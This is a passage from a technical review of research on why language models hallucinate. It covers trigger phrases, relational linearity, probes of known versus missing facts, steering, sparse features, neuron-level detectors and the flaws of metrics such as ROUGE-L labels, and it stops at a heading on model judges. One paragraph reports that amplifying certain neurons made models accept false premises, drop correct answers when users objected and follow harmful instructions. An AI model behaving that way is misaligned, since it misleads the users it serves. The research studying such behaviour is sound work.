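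The evidence from ordinary training text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo, an open model, for people who met two conditions, such as male nurses, and compared its answers with counts from its training text. The model often met one condition and ignored the other. But for female AI scientists, their search found 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The model still named Fei-Fei Li, so the search had probably missed relevant text.

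The effect of size is surprising, since Hron and colleagues found that larger models hallucinated less on the facts in Google's Knowledge Graph. Both results can be true because a larger model may remember more facts overall while also learning common patterns more strongly, and $R$ counts only errors in which a common answer replaces a rarer one.

### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Overshadowing experiments start with a known pair of competing facts. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, start with a hallucination and look for the part of the prompt that triggered it. They search for subsequences, which are tokens taken in order but not necessarily next to each other. The association between a subsequence $s$ of the prompt and a piece $o$ of the output is

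$$\Psi(o,s) = \log\frac{\Pr(o \text{ in output} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{\Pr(o \text{ in output})}$$

If a name appears in 2% of outputs overall but in 40% of outputs when the prompt contains a certain phrase, the association is $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits. In one example, a model completes a text about a singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, although John was born in England. He wrote songs for the film, and the word "never" doesn't cancel the association.

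To find a trigger, a program makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died". It scores each token by how often the hallucination appears when that token is present, keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens, and adds another token to each. It repeats this until the subsequences reach the desired length.

Sun and colleagues then kept half of the prompt's tokens, filled in the rest in four different ways, and counted how often the same hallucination returned. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it returned 46.5% of the time using the new method, compared with 19.8% for the best older method for finding influential words. With OLMo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because it looks for tokens that reproduce the error in many contexts, while the older methods look for tokens that matter in one.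 On one set of numerical questions, the error returned more than half the time with every method tested on the Llama model.

This procedure changes the prompt, so it can show which words trigger an error, but it doesn't show that the model knew the right answer. In one case, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary. The model had no web access and described a different paper, the one that introduced Adam, a well-known training algorithm. The trigger was the link itself, including a few digits of the paper's number, and the model still named the Adam paper when random words replaced the rest of the prompt. The association explains why the model chose that paper, but it was guessing because it couldn't read the linked one.

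OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could also check where its associations came from. They found a correlation of 0.72 between how often documents containing a trigger also contained the hallucinated phrase and how often the trigger reproduced the error. This supports the idea that models learn these associations from text, but they did not retrain the model with the associations removed.

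They also propose that association can account for almost every kind of hallucination. A much stronger association with the wrong answer produces a confident error, and two weak associations produce a random one. The second case includes facts that appeared once or never in the training data. Because the theory covers missing knowledge, it can't be evidence against missing knowledge as a cause of hallucination.

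### Applying a pattern to an unknown subject

A model may find it easier to invent an answer when a relation follows a regular pattern. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, tested this idea using the vectors with which a model represents words. A relation is linear, in their sense, if one formula turns the vector $\mathbf{s}$ of any subject into approximately the vector $\mathbf{o}$ of the matching object:

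$$\hat{\mathbf{o}} = W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

For the relation between landmarks and countries, the same matrix $W$ and vector $\mathbf{b}$ would map the Eiffel Tower to France and the Colosseum to Italy.

The researchers fitted $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ for each relation on three-quarters of a set of real examples and tested them on the rest. Their score uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

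$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of }\bigl[\cos(\hat{\mathbf{o}},\mathbf{o}) - \cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{o})\bigr]$$

If applying the formula raises the cosine from 0.05 to 0.90, the score is 0.85. In the paper's examples, the relation between a landmark and its country scores 0.94, and the one between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62.

The researchers then asked 3,000 questions about invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. Asked which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to, one model answered "Scorpius". Any specific answer counted as a hallucination. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged five of the questions as possibly involving a real name. In four models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, relations that were more linear had higher hallucination rates. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, so linearity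 accounted for a third to 70% of the variation in hallucination rates among the relations.

These are correlations across only 15 relations, and Lu and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of a cause. Linear relations may just have fewer possible answers, and guessing a country is easier than inventing a chief executive's name. The researchers controlled for this in six ways, and the association remained significant in all but one. It lost significance when they controlled for the effective number of answers, which is $e^H$ for an entropy of $H$ nats and equals the actual number when all answers are equally common. To test the cause directly, an experimenter would have to alter the model's representation of a relation and see whether the model's answers changed.

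The instructions also had a large effect on hallucination. In the main test, the researchers told the models to answer with a short phrase. When the instructions were instead to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, hallucinations almost disappeared in most of the models. The models could therefore often detect unfamiliar subjects, and linearity mattered mainly when the instructions made them likely to guess.

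By design, the models lacked the relevant knowledge in all of these errors, so the study can't show that models hallucinate about things they know. But its results are a problem for Shibata's theory, which predicts that models hallucinate less when they grasp relationships better. When the models gave an answer about a real subject, they were indeed more accurate on linear relations, but they also invented answers about unknown subjects most readily for those relations. Their wrong answers about real subjects were also more plausible for linear relations, for instance naming the wrong country.

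### Errors on known facts

To show that a model misused a fact, a tester has to check that the model knows it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that broadly fits both scientists, then a decisive fact that rules one out, and the model has to pick the other. Two separate probes then check whether the model knows how the decisive fact applies to each scientist. The models had no web access.

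| Model and setting | Errors, all questions | Errors when both probes were right | Errors when a probe was wrong | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
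| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

The last column understates the importance of missing knowledge. Gemini passed both probes on at least 97% of the questions, so most of its errors would involve known facts even if missing knowledge made errors much more likely. Its error rate was in fact about ten times higher when it failed a probe.

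A better comparison is to estimate how many errors each model would make if its error rate on every question matched its rate after passing both probes. Total errors would fall by 7% for DeepSeek without reasoning and by 58% for Claude with high thinking, with the other models in between. By this estimate, knowing the decisive fact would prevent some errors but leave many others. The estimate assumes that questions where a model failed a probe are not harder in other ways.

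The probes also don't fully rule out missing knowledge. They cover the decisive fact but not the rest of the biography, so a model could reject the right scientist because it was wrong about some other detail. It could also pass a probe by guessing. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The profiles would help models that had trouble recalling or combining what they knew, but also models that lacked some of the details.

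Switching Claude from low to high thinking cut the number of errors by 74%, although it added no facts to the model's weights. The share of questions on which Claude passed both probes also rose, from 76% to 86%, so the test of what Claude knows also depends on how long it thinks. More thinking barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts, meaning patterns so common in training text that they outweigh the details of the question. They illustrate the idea with a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because text about short distances usually does, although the car has to get there too. In their theory,

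$$\frac{\Pr(\text{shortcut answer})}{\Pr(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\text{training frequency of the shortcut}}{\text{training frequency of the correct pattern}}$$

If the shortcut is 20 times as common, the model should favour it by at least about 20 to one. But the proof assumes that the prompt's wording doesn't shift the balance between the two patterns, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version allows the prompt to shift the balance by a limited amount, and the model then favours the shortcut only if it is common enough.

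The researchers did not measure how common the shortcuts were in training text or vary their frequency, and they acknowledge that they can't identify frequency as the cause of any particular error. They did rule out a simple preference for famous people, because errors were less common in all eight settings when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They infer only by elimination that narrower associations are responsible, such as a link between a scientist and an award.

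A second test consists of 500 everyday choices, and each prompt contains the constraint that decides the answer. For example, a mechanic wants to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused these errors, since the questions need little beyond common sense. Gemini's low error rate on the questions about scientists is harder to interpret, because Gemini helped write them.

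Errors about the scientists were also hard to detect without outside evidence. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, and the best detector based on internal activations reached 0.66. A program that checked the answer against both scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

### How much these mechanisms explain

In these studies, researchers chose questions, invented subjects or built training data to bring out the kind of error they wanted to study. The results show that associations can cause errors, sometimes when the model has the information it needs. But none of the researchers measured how many false answers in a representative sample from a chatbot came from misread relationships, so the results don't support the claim that most hallucinations arise this way.

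Estimating that share would also require a rule for errors with two causes. One option is to classify each error by the change that would have corrected it. For the Adam paper, giving GPT-4o the text of the right paper would probably have fixed the error. Removing the misleading association would not have, because the model still couldn't have read the paper. By that rule, the error belongs under missing knowledge, although the association determined which wrong answer the model gave.

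Some common hallucinations, such as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, involve no misread relationship. The model correctly parsed the question as a request for the date of Kalai's birthday, but it could not have inferred that date from relationships among other facts.

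## Separating missing knowledge from knowledge wrongly used

A model that gives a false answer may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and fail to use it. A missing fact has to come from outside the model, for instance from a search, while rewording the question may be enough to bring out a fact the model already has. Researchers can't read a list of facts off a model's weights, so they try to tell the two cases apart by asking the question in other ways or by examining what happens inside the network as it answers.

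### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues treat a fact as accessible if any equivalent way of asking produces the right answer. They reword a question that a model got wrong, usually about ten times. They combine each rewording with several instructions, such as a request for a concise answer without explanation, and with several settings for how randomly the model samples tokens.

Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the model answers 1910 instead of 1911. The tester then rephrases the question several times without adding hints, for example as "In what year did Marie Curie receive the chemistry Nobel?" If the model answers 1911 at least once, the error is labeled recoverable. If it never answers 1911 but at least one answer expresses uncertainty or a lack of knowledge, the label is expressed uncertainty. If every answer is wrong and unhedged,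 the error is labeled persistent.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They wrote 30 rewordings of each question and used five sampling settings. They labelled the errors twice, first with three instructions that asked only for an answer, then with a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

Labels based on ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.8. The labels also mostly stayed the same when the token-sampling settings changed. Llama gave identical text across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels matched 85% of the time.

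A rewording could accidentally give the answer away, so Kim and colleagues measured how much each one changed the log-probability of the right answer, much as ECLIPSE compares an answer's log-probability with and without a document. The changes centred near zero for both recoverable and persistent errors, so hints don't explain why rewording produced right answers only for the recoverable ones. But this result describes the rewordings as a whole, and the few that produced a right answer may have raised its probability considerably.

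Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. The table gives the label shares and the average results for the methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. Each cell has two figures, the first without the invitation to say "I don't know" and the second with it.

| | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
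|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors | 62% → 64% | 36% → 4% | 2% → 32% |
| Average detector score | 0.43 → 0.42 | 0.54 → 0.42 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Errors the detectors missed | 35.6% → 35.9% | 34.2% → 50.4% | 22.9% → 30.8% |
| Detected errors that methods corrected | 29.5% → 30.4% | 3.9% → 2.2% | 0% → 0.4% |

With the invitation, most persistent errors became expressed uncertainty. A question gets that label if the model says "I don't know" in even one attempt, so the change doesn't show that the models reliably declined those questions.

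Detectors gave their highest scores to questions labeled as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they don't regard expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. But each label applies to a question, not to a single response. Without the invitation, the models expressed uncertainty on only 2% of the questions they got wrong, so nearly all of the 32% must have received a confident wrong answer to the original question, and detectors were right to flag those answers. The scores also varied widely among methods, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3, larger than most of the gaps between labels.

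The gap in corrections between recoverable and persistent errors is larger and more consistent, but it partly results from how the errors are labeled. The median recoverable question got a right answer on 17% of its rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Rewording a question would therefore fix some recoverable errors, but by definition no persistent ones if the tester had already tried those wordings. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, far more than other methods did. They still corrected recoverable errors more often, perhaps because the material they supplied didn't always contain the missing fact.

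Few researchers make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 23% treated detecting hallucination as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Another 15% concluded that a model needed new knowledge, but most of those had not checked whether changing the wording, instructions or decoding removed the error. In a survey of 24 first authors in hallucination research, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge as one of the most important ways to classify hallucinations.

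### Persistent errors and missing facts

A persistent error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since an untried wording might still elicit it. Each new wording can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but not the reverse, so Kim and colleagues call the share of persistent errors an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge.

The upper bound on missing knowledge has to include expressed uncertainty, because a model that says it doesn't know a date may well be right. Adding expressed uncertainty to the 4% of errors that stayed persistent after the invitation raises the bound to 36%, close to the 38% without the invitation.

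The bound also assumes that a right answer shows knowledge. Ten rewordings, three instructions and five settings make 150 attempts. If a model picked a birthday at random every time, the chance of hitting the right date at least once would be

$$1-\left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{150} \approx 34\%$$

and the test would then label the error recoverable. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance would differ, but the problem is worse for questions with fewer plausible answers, such as which country a city is in. Some of the 62% may be lucky guesses. With ten attempts instead of 150, the chance for a birthday drops below 3%. Kim and colleagues do recommend a lighter version of the test, with about ten rewordings and little or no randomness. Requiring several right answers would reduce the problem further.

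### Ignorance and error

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, started with questions a model reliably got right and tried to make it fail. They collected six answers to each question, five of them sampled with some randomness. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was, and they set aside the questions in between.

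They then asked about the known facts again in four ways: telling the model to be accurate, imitating how a particular kind of person might ask, adding a story with typing errors about a weak student taking a hard test, and putting three wrong answers to other questions in the prompt. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong, most often when the prompt contained the wrong answers. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful.

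Kim and colleagues' 62% is a share of errors, so these percentages aren't comparable with it. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, reports that 66% of the TriviaQA questions counted as known to Llama under the six-answer rule, and that Llama never answered another 31% correctly. In the setting that asked for accuracy, Llama got 5.3% of the known questions wrong, which is 3.5% of all questions. If it also got the entire 31% wrong, known facts accounted for only about a tenth of its errors in these two groups.

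The two projects use different questions and different standards for judging whether a model knows the answer. One test counts an error as recoverable if the model gives one right answer in 150 attempts, while the other counts an answer as known only if the model gets it right six times out of six. The median recoverable question gets a right answer on 13% to 17% of its rewordings, so it would seldom count as known under the stricter rule.

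The groups that Simhi and colleagues defined responded differently to correction. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on missing ones. The wording of the instruction may not have mattered much, since it still corrected 17% to 34% of the errors on known facts in the setting that already asked for accuracy. These questions were chosen because the model answered them correctly under an ordinary prompt, so almost any further change to the prompt might have restored some of the correct answers.

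*HACK* repeats the comparison by changing the model's internal state instead of its prompt, a technique known as steering. The researchers averaged the internal states that accompany true answers, $F$, and those that accompany false ones, $H$, then pushed the current state $E$ towards the first average:

$$E' = E + \alpha(F-H)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, which was applied to 48 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on missing ones. The push contains no new facts about the question, so the 5% to 7% suggests that a model can know a fact even after six failed answers, though some of these corrections may be lucky guesses. Steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected, so a failed correction is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

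Different models also failed on different known facts. On TriviaQA, the sets of facts known to any two models had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.82. Among facts that both models knew, the similarity between their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16 across TriviaQA and a second question set. A list of known facts that one model gets wrong is therefore of little use for testing another. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) add in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can make such errors with high certainty, in which case methods such as semantic entropy are likely to miss them.

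Failed recall may matter more in larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and attributed more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall. This share was larger in stronger models. The leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts when they answered directly, but only 11% to 12% when they reasoned first, though some of that improvement could come from inferring answers rather than recalling them. Recall also depended on how popular a fact was, which makes it harder to attribute errors to rare facts, because a model may have stored a rare fact and still be unable to produce it when asked.

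### Dividing blame between the prompt and the model

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, ask instead whether the prompt or the model is to blame. For one model, let $h_i$ be the hallucination rate with prompt style $i$, and let $\bar h$ be the average over $n$ styles. Their prompt sensitivity is the average distance from that mean:

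$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_i-\bar h|$$

Hallucination rates of 20%, 30% and 40% for one model on three different prompts give a sensitivity of 0.067. Model variability is the same calculation for different models on one prompt. High sensitivity with low variability points to the prompt as the cause, while low sensitivity with high variability points to the model.

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tested five open models with five prompt styles. Vague or misleading prompts gave an average hallucination rate of 38.3%, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning gave 18.1%. They classed LLaMA 2's hallucinations as mainly due to prompts, DeepSeek 67B's as mainly due to the model, and the other three models' as mixed.

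This measure of prompt sensitivity is little help in identifying missing knowledge, because the prompts weren't equivalent. One style included worked examples, and one misleading prompt suggested that the Swiss capital was Geneva. The measure also compares overall error rates instead of tracking the answers to each question. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 30 wrong with one prompt and questions 31 to 60 wrong with another. Its error rate is the same both times, so its prompt sensitivity is zero, even though it answers every missed question correctly with the other prompt.

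The classification's cutoffs are the medians of the five models' scores, so a model's category depends on which other models are in the comparison. Mistral 7B scored below both medians, 0.078 against 0.079 for sensitivity and 0.053 against 0.057 for variability. By the paper's rules it should be "unclassified", but the results table lists it as mixed.

### Looking up a fact and selecting it

Evidence from inside a network can show where an answer went wrong, especially when changing one component changes the answer. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy one component's output from the first run into the second. If the second answer moves towards the first, that component carries information that affects the answer.

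Other studies use sparse features, which researchers find by training a second network to express the model's internal state as a combination of a few entries from a long list. Many of these entries correspond to recognisable topics or situations, and researchers can strengthen or weaken one to see what changes.

Lei Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, traced factual errors to two stages of recall. In the lower layers, feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, gather information about the subject. In the upper layers, attention heads select the piece needed to complete the prompt. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the first stage might gather Paris, iron and 1889, and the second should select Paris.

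"Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations" traces factual errors in Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-J to two internal failures. In some errors, the lower layers supplied too little information about the subject. In others, the upper layers failed to select the right answer. A correction method aimed at restoring these two stages outperformed the alternatives tested. The selection failure is the clearest internal example of knowledge wrongly used. The lower-layer failure is harder to interpret, because the fact may be absent from the weights or may be stored there without the prompt retrieving it.

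### Recognising a name

A model can also misjudge whether it knows enough to answer. Javier Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found sparse features in Gemma 2 models that respond to familiar names, such as those of well-known athletes or films, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Turning up a feature for familiar names made the chat model invent facts about unknown subjects that it would otherwise have declined to discuss, while turning up a feature for unfamiliar names made it refuse questions about subjects it knew.

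In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features linked to declining a question are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the known-name features, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

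The same mechanism may explain some ordinary errors. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress a refusal even though the model couldn't recall a suitable paper. The model may lack the specific fact but answer because it recognises the name, so this kind of error is hard to classify as either missing or misused knowledge.

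Turning these features up or down mainly changed whether the models answered. It didn't give them the missing facts. By contrast, the steering in *HACK* and the corrections by Yu and colleagues turned some wrong answers into right ones.

### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, the basic units of the feed-forward blocks, whose activity distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. They asked six models TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept, for each model, 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without declining. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by neuron activity, with a penalty that favored using few neurons. The classifier used less than 0.1% of the neurons and was 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons.

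The classifier compared facts the model got right with facts it consistently got wrong, so the neurons may partly reflect missing knowledge. It also worked on biomedical questions and, for most of the models, on questions about invented subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, its accuracy on invented subjects was 43%, lower than that of a classifier using random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. Stronger activity generally made the models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up right answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Reducing the activity generally had the opposite effect. These results link the neurons to a readiness to go along with the user, but they don't show that suppressing them turns a wrong factual answer into a right one. Gao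 and colleagues acknowledge that simply scaling the neurons' activity is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) later applied a similar method to Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Switching off nine such neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined to answer more often instead of making more false statements. Cavus and colleagues also didn't test whether the change had damaged the model's general abilities.

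They did confirm that a few neurons can help detect errors, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on a set of web questions. But the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. The method selected 22 neurons across the three question sets, none of them in all three, and the activity of 19 closely tracked that of a neuron it left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one is kept.

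A detector can transfer to new data even when the selected neurons don't. The detector that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the biomedical questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer across six subject areas in five models with three to eight billion parameters. Their detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the subject area they were trained on and 0.563 in other areas. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the network's neurons.

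Their areas also differed in the type of task, however. The tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code, and the researchers counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. There is little reason to expect a detector trained on failed recall to recognise a wrong moral judgement. The poor transfer may therefore be partly due to labelling several kinds of mistake as hallucination.

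Evidence that the other mechanisms carry over to other models is limited. Yu and colleagues found their two kinds of failure in three families of models, though all three are old and small by current standards. Ferrando's features came from a base model, and Cavus and colleagues note that they also affected the chat version's behaviour. Anthropic's known-name circuit was found in a single model whose weights are private, so outside researchers can look for similar circuits in open models but can't repeat the experiment on the original.

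## How the measures are validated

Researchers can check a measure of hallucination by comparing its results with human judgments, or with a known truth in data they built themselves. They can also test it on models, languages and tasks that weren't used to design it. If the measure comes with a claim about what causes the errors, they can change that cause and see whether the errors change as predicted.

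A measure can pass one of these checks without being put through the others. Shibata's scale works on ciphers whose dictionaries the tester knows, but nobody has compared it with a count of false statements. Changing a cause is the hardest check to run cleanly because other things tend to change with it. Miao and Kearns made a model's calibration worse by repeating some training examples, but the repetition may also have narrowed what the model wrote about.

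### AUROC and agreement between raters

AUROC, the chance that a hallucination outscores a correct answer, counts a tie as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$$

Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score true answers higher than false ones. Because every pair contains one false and one true answer, AUROC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

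The labels often come from human raters, who sometimes disagree. Cohen's kappa corrects their rate of agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose they agree on 90% of answers. If each rater calls half of the answers false, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each rater calls only 10% of the answers false, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44.

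### Automatic metrics and human labels

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of automatic hallucination metrics across four datasets, 37 language models and five methods of choosing tokens. Only two of the datasets came with labelled responses. In Begin, people judged whether replies from older dialogue systems, including GPT-2, were faithful to a supplied text. In HaluEval, ChatGPT was prompted to write the false answers, so the labels largely reflect how each answer was produced.

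The table gives weighted F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinations) with recall (the share of hallucinations that the metric flags). The weighted version also computes F1 for the faithful responses and averages the two scores, weighting each by the number of responses of that kind. The last row shows what a program would score by flagging every response, calculated from the share of hallucinations in each set. The first three columns are the parts of Begin.

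| Metric | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Combination of five metrics | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| K-BertScore, similarity in meaning to the source | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
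| Q², which turns a response into questions about the source | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| UniEval consistency score | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Flagging every response | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

More than 80% of the replies in the first two sets were unfaithful, so a metric can score well on them by flagging every reply. At its best cutoff, the consistency score flagged all but one reply in each. On TopicalChat, no metric beat flagging every reply, and the judge scored slightly below that baseline. The judge still had the highest average, 0.74, mainly because it didn't score very low on any set. Critic did well on Begin but dropped to about 0.5 on HaluEval, while Q² did much better on HaluEval's questions than on any part of Begin.

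The metrics also tended to give conflicting results, partly because they treat abstentions differently. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models got low scores on K-BertScore but better ones from Critic and the judge because they often declined to answer. The judge's instructions also counted a response as a hallucination if it went beyond the source text or the listed answers, even if it was consistent with them, so a true extra detail could count as an error.

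The other two datasets supplied questions for the 37 models. By most metrics, models hallucinated less after they were trained to follow instructions, and when the program generating their text favoured the most probable text instead of sampling at random. These responses had no human labels, so the findings depend on the metrics being accurate.

### Labels based on shared words

Researchers who test detectors on thousands of answers seldom have people label every answer. Many have instead used ROUGE-L, a score from summarisation research. It is an F1 score based on the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Researchers commonly label an answer a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

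Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra". The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shares one word with it, which gives a precision of 1/6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.29, so the rule labels this correct answer a hallucination. If the reference is "The capital is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney" shares three of its four words, has an F1 of 0.75 and counts as correct.

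In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) scored the same detectors on three question sets, first with ROUGE-L labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. The table gives average AUROCs, with those for ROUGE-L labels first.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
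| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |

Perplexity had the largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584, with Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Janiak and colleagues report this as 45.9% because they divide the difference by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. The detector lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5. But word overlap doesn't inflate every result, since three of the four detectors in the table did at least slightly better on Llama's answers under the judge's labels.

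Answer length explains much of the inflation. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L cutoff, and were therefore labeled hallucinations, whether or not they were right. Any score that rises with length therefore appears to detect hallucinations. EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across several answers, correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised one AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.85 to 0.96.

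Answer length also carries some real information about correctness, because the answers that the judge called wrong tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A new detector should at least beat answer length, which takes almost no computation once the answers exist.

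The researchers checked the judge's labels against those of three people, who labelled 200 of Mistral's answers with a kappa of 0.80. The people agreed with about 74% of the judge's "wrong" labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure is a typical accuracy. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector scores better for flagging "I don't know".

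### Language models as judges

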